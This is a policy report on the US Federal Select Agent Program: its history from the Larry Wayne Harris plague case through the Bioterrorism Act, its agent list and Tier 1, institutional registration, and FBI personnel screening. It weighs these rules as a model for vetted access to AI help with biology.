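# Select agent rules and personnel screening as a model for vetted access to AI help with biology

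## Background: controls on dangerous pathogens and on AI help with biology

In the United States, a laboratory that wants to keep anthrax bacteria, ricin or foot-and-mouth virus needs the government's permission, and so does every person who will handle them. These are *select agents*, pathogens and toxins that the government lists because they may severely threaten human, animal or plant health. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture's inspection service (APHIS) jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which enforces the rules. CDC covers agents that harm people, and APHIS covers those that harm animals and plants. The list has 63 agents and toxins, according to the program's *About Us* page, and 230 institutions were registered in 2024.

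AI companies have recently begun to build something that looks similar, usually called *trusted access*. Their public models refuse some questions about biology, while scientists who pass a vetting process can get fuller answers. Congress wrote the pathogen rules for physical materials, but the government has used them for more than twenty years to decide which biologists may have dangerous materials, so they are an obvious place to look for a template.

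### From mail-order plague to the Bioterrorism Act

Under American law on biological weapons, the legality of holding a pathogen at first depended on the owner's purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents held without a peaceful justification and names no particular organisms. Congress put the treaty into domestic law with the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989. The National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) explains that a prosecutor using that statute had to prove that a pathogen's owner lacked peaceful intentions. There was no list of agents and no register of who held them.

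In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist and one-time member of the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of *Yersinia pestis*, the bacterium that causes plague, from the American Type Culture Collection in Maryland. The company, the largest commercial repository of its kind in the world, sold him the vials. A telephone operator there grew suspicious and the company called the authorities, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Man Arrested in Probe of Illegal Shipment of Plague Bacteria*. Investigators found the vials in the glove compartment of his car.

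Prosecutors learned that no federal law restricted possession of the bacterium, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*, so they charged Harris with fraud for claiming that the order was for his employer. He pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and received 18 months' probation. The samples had lost much of their potency. Harris maintained that he was trying to prevent germ warfare, and the Los Angeles Times' *Community Infected by Germ-Warfare Fears* (1998) describes a town still unsure three years later whether to believe him. Because the law depended on purpose, a case under it would have rested mostly on whether he was telling the truth.

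According to a CDC brochure on the program's origins, a laboratory sending a human pathogen to a customer in 1995 needed no licence or registration and did not have to report the shipment to the federal government. Congress dealt with shipments first. Section 511 of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, *104th Congress Public Law 132*, required the health secretary to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. From April 1997, when the rules took effect, a registered laboratory could send a listed agent only to another registered laboratory and had to report the transfer.

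Congress's findings at the top of section 511 of the statute state that both the transfer and the possession of hazardous agents should be regulated, but the duties that follow cover only transfer. A laboratory that held listed pathogens did not have to tell anyone about them so long as it did not transfer them, and the National Research Council describes registration in this period as mainly a matter of notification. An applicant laboratory had to show that it had the right containment equipment, but nobody checked its staff, and the rules did not cover whether a technician had been convicted of a violent crime.

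In the autumn of 2001, someone posted four letters containing anthrax. They made 22 people ill and killed five, and cleaning the contaminated offices cost more than $23 million, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism* history. The FBI later attributed the letters to Bruce Ivins, a researcher at an Army biodefence laboratory who had no need to order pathogens by post. Congress passed two statutes long before the FBI reached that conclusion, but they had already extended the law's focus from shipments of pathogens to the people and institutions that held them.

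The first was a criminal statute, Section 817 of the *USA PATRIOT Act* (2001), which made it an offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to knowingly possess a biological agent "of a type or in a quantity" that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. This closed the gap that had embarrassed the Harris prosecutors. They would now have to show that three vials of plague in a car made no sense as research, but would not have to prove what he had meant to do with them.

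The same section created the category of *restricted person*, someone whom the law bars from select agents altogether. It covers people who

- are under indictment for, or have a conviction for, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison;
- are fugitives from justice, or unlawful users of controlled drugs;
- are in the country illegally, or are nationals of a state that the US government has designated a sponsor of terrorism, unless they hold permanent residence;
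- have been committed to a mental institution, or found by a court or similar body to be what the statute calls "a mental defective";
- have a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces.

Almost everything on that list is a matter of record or legal status, so an official with the right databases can check most of it without meeting the person. But nothing on the list directly measures what the person intends.

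The PATRIOT Act made it a crime for a restricted person to work with a select agent, but it set up no system to enforce the ban. No agency was looking for restricted people, and employers had no way to find out who they were. *Laboratory Biosafety Regulation*, a side-by-side comparison of the old and new law prepared for universities, shows that the Act added offences but left the 1996 regulatory regime unchanged.

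The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of June 2002 (the Bioterrorism Act) remains the legal basis of the program. Its provisions on human pathogens are in the U.S. Code's title *The Public Health and Welfare*. Laboratories must register to possess or use select agents, as well as to transfer them. The government keeps a national database of which laboratories hold which agents, and it can inspect the laboratories. Laboratories must promptly report a theft or loss, which in practice obliges them to keep an inventory. They may give access only to individuals with a "legitimate need", must send their names to the government at least every five years, and must deny access to anyone whom the Attorney General identifies as a restricted person. The government may also refuse someone whom federal agencies reasonably suspect of a terrorist crime, of knowing involvement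 with a terrorist or violent organisation, or of being an agent of a foreign power.

Background checks and need-based access were both new to this field. *Laboratory Biosafety Regulation* warned that need-based access would probably cause problems, since Congress required laboratories to judge who "needs" a pathogen but gave them no criteria. The Act also gave the Department of Agriculture comparable powers over animal and plant diseases, where it had previously regulated only imports and domestic movement.

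The new rules took effect in February 2003, and laboratories had until November of that year to register or stop work. In a presentation for its twentieth anniversary, the Federal Select Agent Program (2023) calls the CDC's oversight before 2003 "more hands-off" and says active inspection began that year.

Congress also tried to keep these rules from hindering ordinary science. In its 1996 findings, it said that people with legitimate objectives should keep their access to these agents, and the 2002 Act requires the regulator to pursue the same aim. The Act exempts clinical laboratories that come across a listed agent while diagnosing a patient, provided they report it and then destroy or transfer it properly. It also exempts most licensed medical products and allows temporary exemptions in a public health emergency. An applicant who is refused can ask for a review and then go to court, though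 the government may show the judge secret evidence that the applicant never sees in full.

### Agent, institution, person

The CDC's *About the Federal Select Agent Program* says the 2002 Act was meant to create a regulator that could dictate "who, how, and where". In practice, the government controls all three, and access depends on all of them at once.

Suppose a microbiologist at a university wants to study the anthrax bacterium. The rules apply because the bacterium is on the list; they would not apply to an unlisted relative. Her university must be a *registered entity*, and its registration must name this agent, the kind of work and the rooms where she will do it. The university must also appoint a *Responsible Official*, who answers to the government for compliance. That official submits the microbiologist's name. She fills in a form and gives her fingerprints, and an FBI unit carries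 out a *security risk assessment*, in which it checks government records for anything that would bar her from access by law. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* page, the program then decides whether to grant access.

The select agent rules require people to work in an approved facility and to pass FBI screening before they handle the pathogens. For *Tier 1 agents*, the subset with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, institutions have also had to judge each person's trustworthiness since 2012, both before granting access and for as long as it lasts.

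### Why AI developers began to sort their users

The AI side needs a few distinctions, because "AI for biology" covers quite different kinds of software.

A *general language model*, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, has learned mostly from text and answers in text. It can explain a paper, plan an experiment or suggest why one failed. A *biological AI model* has learned from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and typically produces biological data as well. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, distinguishes chatbots from tools that produce genetic sequences instead of text in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). For example, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such tools, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked, according to the Hindustan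 Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. According to the same article, a fairly small biological model can be capable if its training data are good, so companies without the largest data centres can also compete in this field.

A *safety classifier* is a smaller AI system that runs alongside a model, screens the questions or the answers, and blocks or reroutes any it classifies as hazardous. Anthropic's Fable, for instance, sends most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8, which the company considers safer in those subjects, according to a Financial Times report that ran in The Irish Times as *Artificial intelligence*. A classifier's weakness is that it screens only text, and a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner can type the same sentence.

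That is the problem of *dual use*, in which the same knowledge serves beneficial and harmful ends. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity on its models, told the newspaper that the information behind a bioweapon is also the information behind an antidote or a vaccine. A developer therefore obstructs medicine by blocking that information for everybody, but may help an attacker by releasing it to everybody. If the question is the same either way, the developer has to consider who is asking, and the leading developers began to do this over 2025 and 2026. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all now vet users for access to advanced capabilities.

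Caution under uncertainty explains much of the timing. Developers worry about *uplift*, which is how much more a person can accomplish with an AI system than without it. Researchers often take "without it" to mean with the internet alone. Uplift in computer hacking is fairly easy to measure, since the whole attack can take place inside a test environment. Measuring it in biology requires slow and expensive laboratory work, and nobody should run the decisive experiment. Guerra told the newspaper that "you can't test someone actually building a bioweapon". David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that scientists have not yet reached a consensus on how large the risk is. In 2026, alarm over the cybersecurity capabilities of new models persuaded many in the industry that biology would be next.

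The companies also have a more positive reason for offering vetted access. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* (May 2026) argues that people who defend against biological threats should have the strongest tools, and that vetted access is the way to provide them. There is also a clear commercial motive, since pharmaceutical companies are customers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June 2026 that these companies already have protocols for staff who handle dangerous biological material, and that AI developers could "piggyback" on them. The pathogen rules are one source of those protocols, so he has in a sense already proposed borrowing from the rules.

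### What a copy would require

In *Catching bugs* (2023), Bill Anderson-Samways and Ashwin Acharya asked whether the same program offered a precedent for licensing the companies that build AI. They thought it did in some respects, but criticised it for reacting to past attacks and for relying on a list that misses engineered pathogens. The question here is about the users of AI. Which parts of the pathogen regime (the list, the registered institution with its Responsible Official, the government records check, the continuing judgement of reliability) could an AI developer or a government copy to decide who gets help with hazardous biology, and what would have to be true of that help for the copy to work?

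Withholding AI help with biology only makes sense if that help provides real uplift. Each part of the pathogen controls also depends on some fact about pathogens, so a system for AI modeled on those controls needs a corresponding fact about AI help.

1. Someone must be able to say in advance which help is hazardous, precisely enough for a classifier or a human reviewer to apply the rule. The pathogen list consists of names. A dangerous question need not contain one.
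2. The supplier must control the supply. Some capable models are *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify them, and in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) Guerra reports that her team found the safeguards on several of these cheap and easy to remove. Vetting achieves less if the people it turns away can go there.
3. The person at the keyboard must be the person who passed the check, and somebody must answer for them. A university can do this for its staff. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* expects AI to draw in more hobbyists and under-resourced laboratories, who may have no institution capable of vouching for them.
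4. Whoever does the vetting needs records worth checking. The Attorney General can search criminal, immigration and national security databases. A software company has no such power of its own.
5. The help must stay with the person who received it, or leave some trace when it moves. A laboratory can count its vials and report one missing.

None of these conditions has to hold perfectly, because the pathogen rules do not work perfectly either. Guerra describes getting information out of a model as one small step on a long pathway that also includes obtaining materials and then building, testing and releasing an agent. Her team treats managed access as part of one of four layers of defence. The other three are controlling materials (for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA), detecting misuse early, and responding to and tracing attacks. By that standard, a vetting scheme is worth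 having if it makes an attack noticeably harder and the burden on legitimate biologists is bearable.

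## How the list of select agents is drawn up and where it stops

The health secretary, acting through the CDC, and the agriculture secretary, acting through APHIS, keep the list. Both agencies regulate *overlap agents*, such as the anthrax bacterium, which threaten both people and livestock. The regulations are in the Code of Federal Regulations at 42 CFR 73 for human health, 9 CFR 121 for animals and 7 CFR 331 for plants.

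The Federal Select Agent Program printed the full list in its 2024 annual report, and the government removed five entries in January 2025, leaving 63. The CDC alone regulates 36 of these, such as smallpox virus and ricin, APHIS alone regulates 19, such as foot-and-mouth disease virus, and both agencies regulate the remaining eight, known as overlap agents.

### Criteria and reviews

Congress set criteria for the health and agriculture secretaries to use in deciding which agents to list. The health secretary must consider how exposure affects people, how contagious the agent is and how it reaches them, and whether effective drugs and vaccines exist. The secretary may add other criteria, including the needs of children and other vulnerable groups. The agriculture secretary's criteria, which appear in APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024), are similar but include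 the effect on the production and sale of farm goods. In the 2018 Farm Bill, Congress also required the agriculture secretary to consider whether the damage that listing an agent would do to research on the disease outweighs the risk of leaving it off.

None of these criteria has a weight or a passing score. The CDC also considers factors of its own, such as how easily someone could alter the agent genetically, according to its December 2024 final rule, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins*.

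Deadliness alone does not put an agent on the list. When APHIS proposed removing African horse sickness virus, a member of the public objected, partly because the virus kills many of the horses it infects. APHIS replied that the law is about whether someone is likely to use the agent for bioterrorism and what would happen if they did. APHIS thought the virus was an unlikely weapon because it needs biting insects to spread, and took it off the list.

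The secretaries must review and republish the list every two years, but the latest completed review took almost five. APHIS asked for comments on possible removals in March 2020, proposed changes in January 2024 and published its final rule that December, on the same day as the CDC. APHIS counts the two years from the end of one review to the start of the next, so by its count the next review must begin by the end of 2026.

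Besides African horse sickness virus, the review removed a crop pathogen and three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and sometimes people. CDC-supervised laboratories had registered the *Brucella* species more often than any other agents, so removing them meaningfully reduced the program's reach. Forty-four comments supported the removal and two opposed it. Supporters argued that the rules were preventing research on vaccines for wildlife. APHIS agreed that the rules were a burden, and added that antibiotics treat the human disease and that deaths are rare. Laboratories no longer need the program's permission to possess these species, but the government's recommended containment is unchanged, so they still have reason to handle the bacteria as carefully as before.

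### What the rules exclude

The regulations do not cover every sample of a listed organism or toxin. They exclude listed organisms in their natural setting, so a farmer whose cattle catch a listed disease does not have to register. They also exclude dead organisms and toxins that no longer work.

Small quantities of toxins are also excluded. Each *principal investigator*, the scientist in charge of a research project, may hold up to a set amount of a toxin without registering. One reason for allowing this is that a toxin, unlike a bacterium, cannot multiply. The supplier must still document that the recipient has a legitimate need for the toxin. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024) records that the latest review doubled the limit for one group of toxins.

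The Federal Select Agent Program excludes weakened strains case by case. An institution requests an exclusion, and the program decides on the evidence whether the strain still poses a severe threat. Many excluded strains are vaccines. An exclusion applies only while the strain is unchanged. For example, the program excludes a vaccine strain of Junín virus, but the CDC confirmed that certain modifications made it more virulent. Versions with those modifications are select agents again, according to the program's *2024 SA Grams* (2024), a series of notices to laboratories.

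### How Tier 1 came about

In its early years, the program applied much the same security rules to smallpox as to a goat virus. In July 2010, President Obama issued Executive Order 13546, directing the government to create a category called Tier 1 for agents chosen by their risk of misuse and their potential to cause mass casualties or devastating effects on the economy, infrastructure or public confidence. He also asked it to consider which agents could be removed from the list.

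It gave both questions to a new Federal Experts Security Advisory Panel, with members from 15 departments, agencies and offices. The panel's *Recommendations Concerning the Select Agent Program* (2010) describes how more than 60 government specialists in the life sciences, public health, law enforcement, security and intelligence scored all 82 agents then on the list against 20 criteria. In general, the agents that the panel proposed for Tier 1 could cause mass casualties or economic devastation, spread easily and infect at a low dose, and someone had tried or was trying to turn them into weapons.

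The list was drawn up less mechanically than the scoring suggests. In November 2010 the panel left botulinum toxin out of Tier 1. In December it added the toxin and the bacteria that produce it, citing further information from the intelligence agencies. In January 2011 it advised against listing the SARS virus at all, but the final rule of October 2012, which created Tier 1, listed it.

The panel recommended removing 25 entries, some of them only particular subtypes of a virus. Of these, goat pox, sheep pox, one other animal pathogen and three toxins were still on the list at the end of 2024. The panel had wanted the government to find other controls for the toxins before removing them.

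Tier 1 now has 15 entries. Twelve come from the panel's revised proposal, and the other three are rinderpest virus, a *Bacillus cereus* variant related to anthrax, and Nipah virus, which was added in January 2025. The CDC proposed moving Nipah to Tier 1 because it passes between people and kills a large share of those it infects. APHIS, which shares responsibility for the virus, mistakenly left the matching change out of its own proposal and added it in the final rule. The CDC also proposed removing the botulinum-producing bacteria from Tier 1 but dropped the idea after public comment and further deliberation.

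Tier 1 agents are a small part of the list, but in 2024, 119 of the 230 registered institutions (52 percent) had permission for at least one.

### Genetic material, modified organisms and restricted experiments

Scientists can make some viruses from genetic material, so the regulations cover genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, as well as the virus itself. They also cover genetic material that encodes a working form of a listed toxin. A listed organism stays on the list after someone modifies it. Laboratories often encounter listed genetic material in ordinary diagnostic work. In 2024 they reported finding genetic material from one listed virus, Eastern equine encephalitis, 338 times, more than any other item they reported to the CDC. The rules apply only to physical material, so nobody needs to register to keep the same genetic sequence as a text file.

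A laboratory registered for an agent still needs specific approval from the program to do certain *restricted experiments* or keep their products. One such experiment is giving a listed agent drug resistance that it is not known to acquire naturally and that could compromise control of the disease. Another is making recombinant or synthetic DNA for the most lethal listed toxins. Anderson-Samways and Acharya report that the program had prevented about ten restricted experiments by late 2021.

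In November 2021 the CDC added a new kind of entry to the list, hybrids of the 2003 SARS virus and SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. These are made by putting genetic material for the older virus's harmful traits into the newer one. The worry was that a hybrid could spread as easily as SARS-CoV-2 and have the higher death rate of SARS. The CDC made the rule effective immediately and took comments afterwards. It also made creating these hybrids a restricted experiment.

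SARS-CoV-2 is not itself a select agent. By 2021 hospitals and laboratories all over the world were handling it, and requiring them all to register would have been absurd. So the CDC had to write an entry based on what a scientist has done to a virus, whereas almost every other entry simply names an agent or toxin.

### What a list of names leaves out

The main objection to relying on a list is that somebody has to think of an agent, as they did with that hybrid, before the rules can cover it. If a scientist made an unlisted virus more dangerous, and the result was not a version of something on the list, the select agent rules would not apply. Anderson-Samways and Acharya, who fault the list on this ground, consider engineered pathogens of this kind the largest biological risk. Canada, by contrast, requires a licence for potentially dangerous work on novel engineered pathogens as well as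 listed ones. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, argues more generally that no number of lists can cover everything life sciences research will produce.

An alternative to listing organisms by name is to regulate genetic sequences by what they do. In a 2010 study of sequence-based classification, a National Research Council committee concluded that scientists could not reliably predict from a sequence whether an organism would be dangerous, and would not be able to in the foreseeable future.

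A gene cannot be classed as dangerous by itself, because whether a microbe causes disease depends on many of its genes acting together and on the host's immune system and tissues. A gene that contributes to disease in one organism may do nothing in another, and harmless microbes share many genes with their harmful relatives. A regulator who judged organisms by their individual genes would therefore flag harmless work and could still miss a dangerous new combination.

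The committee did think that sequences could help with the more modest task of deciding whether a synthesised or altered organism is still the agent on the list. This may be unclear, and a classification based on sequence could draw the boundary more precisely. The committee also described a system of "yellow flags", in which a worrying sequence would prompt a closer look without automatically becoming a regulated item.

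As far as the published evidence shows, later work has not yet overturned the committee's main conclusion, though its "foreseeable future" looks shorter than it did in 2010. Software now predicts the shape of many proteins well from their sequences. The sixteen working virus genomes generated with the Evo models would have seemed remote in 2010, but the researchers had to build and test roughly 300 designs to find them. Those viruses infect bacteria in a dish, which is much simpler than causing disease in a person. None of this amounts to predicting how an unfamiliar genome would behave in people.

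Regulators have started to consider a sequence's function where scientists already know it. For years, companies that sell synthetic DNA screened orders mainly for resemblance to regulated pathogens. In 2023 the health department issued guidance (Federal Register, 2023) that extended screening to sequences that may contribute to harm when placed in a new genetic setting. Under a 2024 White House framework, screening was to move further in that direction from October 2026. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists criteria that might inform the choice of sequences, including scientific evidence that a sequence contributes to disease, how widely its function is known, and how easily it could be misused.

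These criteria require evidence about known sequences, which is a much easier requirement to meet than the one the committee considered, and they would produce a longer and better list. Even these criteria have proved hard to put into practice. The new standard was due to start on 13 October 2026. Eleven days before that, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised. A May 2025 executive order had already directed agencies to revise or replace the framework itself. In September 2026, ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, was still promising the new version on its page *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*.

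### Why the list survives

The argument for listing agents by name is that people can follow the rule. A laboratory manager can look up whether an organism is on the list, an inspector can compare the freezer with the registration, and a prosecutor can tell a jury what the defendant had. Despite their criticism, Anderson-Samways and Acharya grant that checklists are clear and require less expertise from government auditors. They also note that informed experts will disagree about the risk of a pathogen that does not exist yet. A criminal law that depended on resolving such disagreements would be unfair to scientists and hard to enforce.

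This reply seems partly right. A list works well for agents that everyone already accepts are dangerous, and the government seems to have little reason to reconsider the danger of smallpox every time someone applies to work with it. A list is also tempting for anyone who has to filter AI answers, because it is clear. But the reply doesn't address what the list omits. The United States has tried to deal with those omissions through a separate set of policies on research funding, without changing the select agent rules.

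### Policies for what the list omits

From 2012, the government also used a list to decide which federally funded research to review as *dual-use research of concern*. It reviewed only research that involved one of 15 named agents and one of seven kinds of experiment. Guidance in 2017 added reviews of research expected to create enhanced pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. These reviews did not depend on the same list. In 2024 the White House combined the two approaches in a single policy that was to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

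On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research". It required a replacement policy within 120 days and suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous *gain-of-function* research, which could give a biological agent more harmful properties. In September, after the deadline had passed, Reason (2025) reported that no new policy had appeared and that there were signs the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, was still paying for risky virology.

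The replacement finally came out on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes itself as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines with a test in two parts. The work must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

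- making an agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine against it;
- making it resist treatment or evade detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a population more susceptible to it;
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of hospital admissions or serious losses to farming.

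The test doesn't list pathogens by name, so it can cover a virus that nobody has made yet, but somebody has to judge each project. The lead scientist must first attest in writing whether a proposal meets the definition. If it might meet it, a committee of at least five experts at the institution assesses the risks and benefits. If a federal agency wants to fund the work, a new independent federal body reviews it to check that it does not fall into the banned category. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals whose authors said there was nothing to review. A scientist or institution that makes a false statement, or fails to recognise and report dangerous work, can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

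A lot therefore depends on how people read the definition. A project "has the potential" for one of the outcomes if relevant experts would generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", and two reasonable virologists could disagree about which projects qualify. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out five weeks after the policy and urged agencies to adopt objective, defined criteria for the new category, which would provide roughly the clarity that a list had. A critic quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) doubted the need for another oversight committee and asked what specific gap it would fill.

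The policy in effect replaces a list of pathogens with a list of countries, institutions and individuals of concern, which officials must publish within 120 days. It bans funding for work in those countries and for work abroad by those institutions or individuals.

The policy does not ban purely computational research, including developing biological models and using software to design new agents, unless one of the listed foreign parties is involved. It also applies if researchers plan to make the designed agent in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) also reported that the White House did not ban the use of AI in hazardous biology. Its science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor the field.

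Much of this has not yet been implemented. The policy gave agencies until mid-October 2026 to set up the federal review body and until mid-January 2027 to finish their implementing rules. The 2025 suspension of funding stays in force until the guidance and the review system are in place. NIH is also redrafting its general biosafety rules, which currently cover work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend them to all biohazards, with comments open until 19 October.

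Both efforts work through the conditions attached to federal money. The select agent rules, which the new gain-of-function policy expressly leaves unchanged, apply to everyone in the country who holds a listed agent, whoever funds the work. The gain-of-function policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow it, and it states that a complete ban would need new legislation. A company that takes no federal research funds and uses its own money to enhance an unlisted pathogen is still not covered by either the select agent rules or the policy.

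## Registered institutions and the FBI check on individuals

The microbiologist in the earlier example, who wants to study the anthrax bacterium, depends on two applications, her university's and her own. Suppose the university is private and has never held a select agent.

### Registering the laboratory

The university needs a certificate of registration under the federal regulation *Registration and related security risk assessments* (eCFR). Its application lists the agents, the work, the rooms and everyone who will have access. Because the anthrax bacterium is an overlap agent, the university can choose either the CDC or APHIS as its lead agency. The FBI checks the university as an organisation, as it does for applicants outside government generally. Inspectors then visit to confirm that the laboratory matches the application, and the program issues the certificate once the university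 meets all the rules.

A university that wants to start anthrax research can wait years for registration. The latest annual report from the Federal Select Agent Program covers 2024, when officials had 15 applications to review, 12 of them left over from earlier years. They approved seven, including one from 2019, and applicants withdrew two. Applicants may cause some of the delay, since a laboratory can't pass inspection until it is finished.

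The certificate covers only the work that the university described. If the microbiologist wants to change the aims of her project, the university has to apply to amend its registration. In 2024 the program approved 960 amendments to registrations. Of these, 551 modified the description of a research project and 126 added a new project. The university must also renew the whole registration at least every three years.

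She still has to obtain the bacterium, and the program must authorise each transfer in advance. It approved 231 transfers in 2024, including 53 imports, and institutions later cancelled 47 of them. Only two of the transfers the CDC approved that year included the plague bacterium, which Larry Wayne Harris ordered by post in 1995.

Universities make up 36 percent of registered institutions, state and local government laboratories 29 percent, companies 17 percent, federal laboratories 13 percent and private non-profit organisations 5 percent. The total has declined gradually since 2015, and 105 institutions withdrew between 2015 and 2024. The three that left in 2024 all told the program that they no longer needed to work with select agents. They may have changed research interests or decided that the work was no longer worth the trouble, but the figures do not show which.

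### The Responsible Official

Before it can register, the university has to appoint a Responsible Official, who needs FBI clearance like everyone else. The select agent regulations require this person to have the authority to act on the institution's behalf and to be physically present at the site, not just available by telephone. The official must make sure that someone inspects every registered room at least once a year and that the laboratory corrects any problems.

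The official also reports losses and accidents, and tells the program immediately when the institution ends someone's access, giving the reason. The official must then make sure that the person can no longer reach the agents, for instance by collecting keys, changing locks and disabling passwords. Institutions replaced their Responsible Officials 46 times in 2024, so perhaps one in five institutions gets a new one in a typical year.

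The Responsible Official has a conflict of interest, because he or she oversees the compliance of his or her own employer and may have to report a senior colleague or admit to a mistake that embarrasses the institution. But the arrangement has a large practical advantage. The official knows the staff and the building, and is much more likely than a government inspector who visits occasionally to notice that a technician has started coming in at night.

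The university also has to write three plans:

- A *security plan*, based on an assessment of risks at the particular site, explains how staff will control access, keep the inventory, protect relevant computer systems and deal with suspicious people or packages. It must forbid approved staff from sharing their key cards or passwords.
- A *biosafety plan* describes the equipment and procedures that will contain the agent, given what the laboratory intends to do with it.
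- An *incident response plan* covers emergencies such as a theft, an escape of the agent, a fire or a storm.

The university must review these plans every year and test them with drills or exercises. The biosafety plan matters for a comparison with other kinds of access control because much of what registration achieves is protecting honest staff and people who live nearby from accidents, rather than stopping malicious people.

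### Inspection

Inspectors may arrive with or without notice. Renewal inspections typically happen every three years and cover all of an institution's registered rooms and its documents. Between renewals, inspectors may return to check the areas most likely to have problems and whether the laboratory has fixed earlier problems. The program carried out 196 inspections in 2024, fewer than one per registered institution, and some were for new applicants or changes to a building.

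A laboratory that has failed to meet a requirement needs to know quickly. In 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports, 88 percent of them within its target of 30 business days. Inspectors tell the laboratory immediately about anything they find that seriously compromises safety or security.

In *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the program was not fully independent, because the CDC and the Department of Agriculture run some of the laboratories that the program regulates. The GAO also questioned whether inspections concentrated on the riskiest activities. Judging whether a particular project is likely to cause an accident is more useful than finding an incomplete log, but it is also harder.

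### From application to decision

Once the university is registered, the microbiologist can apply for access. Her Responsible Official enters her in the program's online system and obtains an identifying number, which she writes on form FD-961, the application for a security risk assessment. She also answers the form's questions about her history. The official reviews and signs the form, and the university sends it with two fingerprint cards to the FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group in West Virginia.

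In July 2024 the FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group still did not accept electronic fingerprints. Its presentation to laboratories, *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024), lists many common mistakes on the form, such as including nicknames like "Tinkerbell" when the group wants only ordinary short forms like Mike.

A foreign researcher must be in the United States before applying. A work permit alone is not enough, because it does not give the holder a legal immigration status. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* allows the Responsible Official to ask for faster processing for a good reason, such as a public health emergency or a short visit by a prominent scientist.

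The group's analysts search for the applicant in a long list of databases. With fingerprints, they can search the FBI's own criminal and civil records, Defense Department records, immigration and terrorism records at the Department of Homeland Security, and the records of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. With a name and personal details they search, among other things:

- outstanding warrants, the no-fly list and court records;
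- people whom the government has refused permission to buy a firearm;
- mental health records held by the Defense Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs;
- reports of incidents in which the person figures, including traffic incidents and complaints;
- classified FBI databases, which include current federal investigations.

This is far more than a private employer or an AI company could search on its own. But the check only covers records, and it doesn't require anyone to interview the microbiologist, call her former colleagues or ask why she wants to work on anthrax. It also probably turns up less about someone who has spent little time in North America, because the only foreign criminal records the FBI names in its presentation are Canadian.

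The FBI passes its findings to the CDC or APHIS, which decides whether to grant the person access. The agency must deny access to people in some of the categories Congress set out.

### Automatic and discretionary refusals

The program must refuse any restricted person. In 2004 Congress expanded the 2001 definition to include people who act for the government of a state sponsor of terrorism, whatever their nationality, and members and agents of terrorist organisations. The definition in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* now has nine categories. The table lists them, with the number of people the FBI placed in each during 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program.

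| Who is a restricted person | People restricted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Someone under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | 1 |
| Someone convicted in any court of such a crime | 6 |
| A fugitive from justice | 0 |
| An unlawful user of a controlled drug | 3 |
| A foreign national in the United States illegally | 7 |
| Someone whom a court or similar body has "adjudicated as a mental defective", or who has been committed to a mental institution | 1 |
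| A national of a state sponsor of terrorism who is not a permanent US resident, or anyone acting for such a state's government | 0 |
| Someone with a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces | 0 |
| A member or agent of a terrorist organisation | 0 |

Some of these categories are much broader than one would expect from a concern about bioterrorism. A conviction counts if the crime was punishable by more than a year in prison, even if the offender never served any. The crime need not be violent, and the statute sets no time limit on how long a conviction counts. Marijuana use counts because the drug is illegal under federal law. The FBI warned laboratories in 2024 that using it within the past year could bar a researcher even in a state that permits it.

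The program also has discretion to refuse, limit or withdraw access on four other grounds. Three come from the 2002 Act and apply when a person is reasonably suspected of committing a terrorist crime, being knowingly involved with a terrorist or violent organisation, or acting as an agent of a foreign power. The program adds a fourth, which applies when refusing access is necessary to protect public health and safety, or animals, plants and products made from them.

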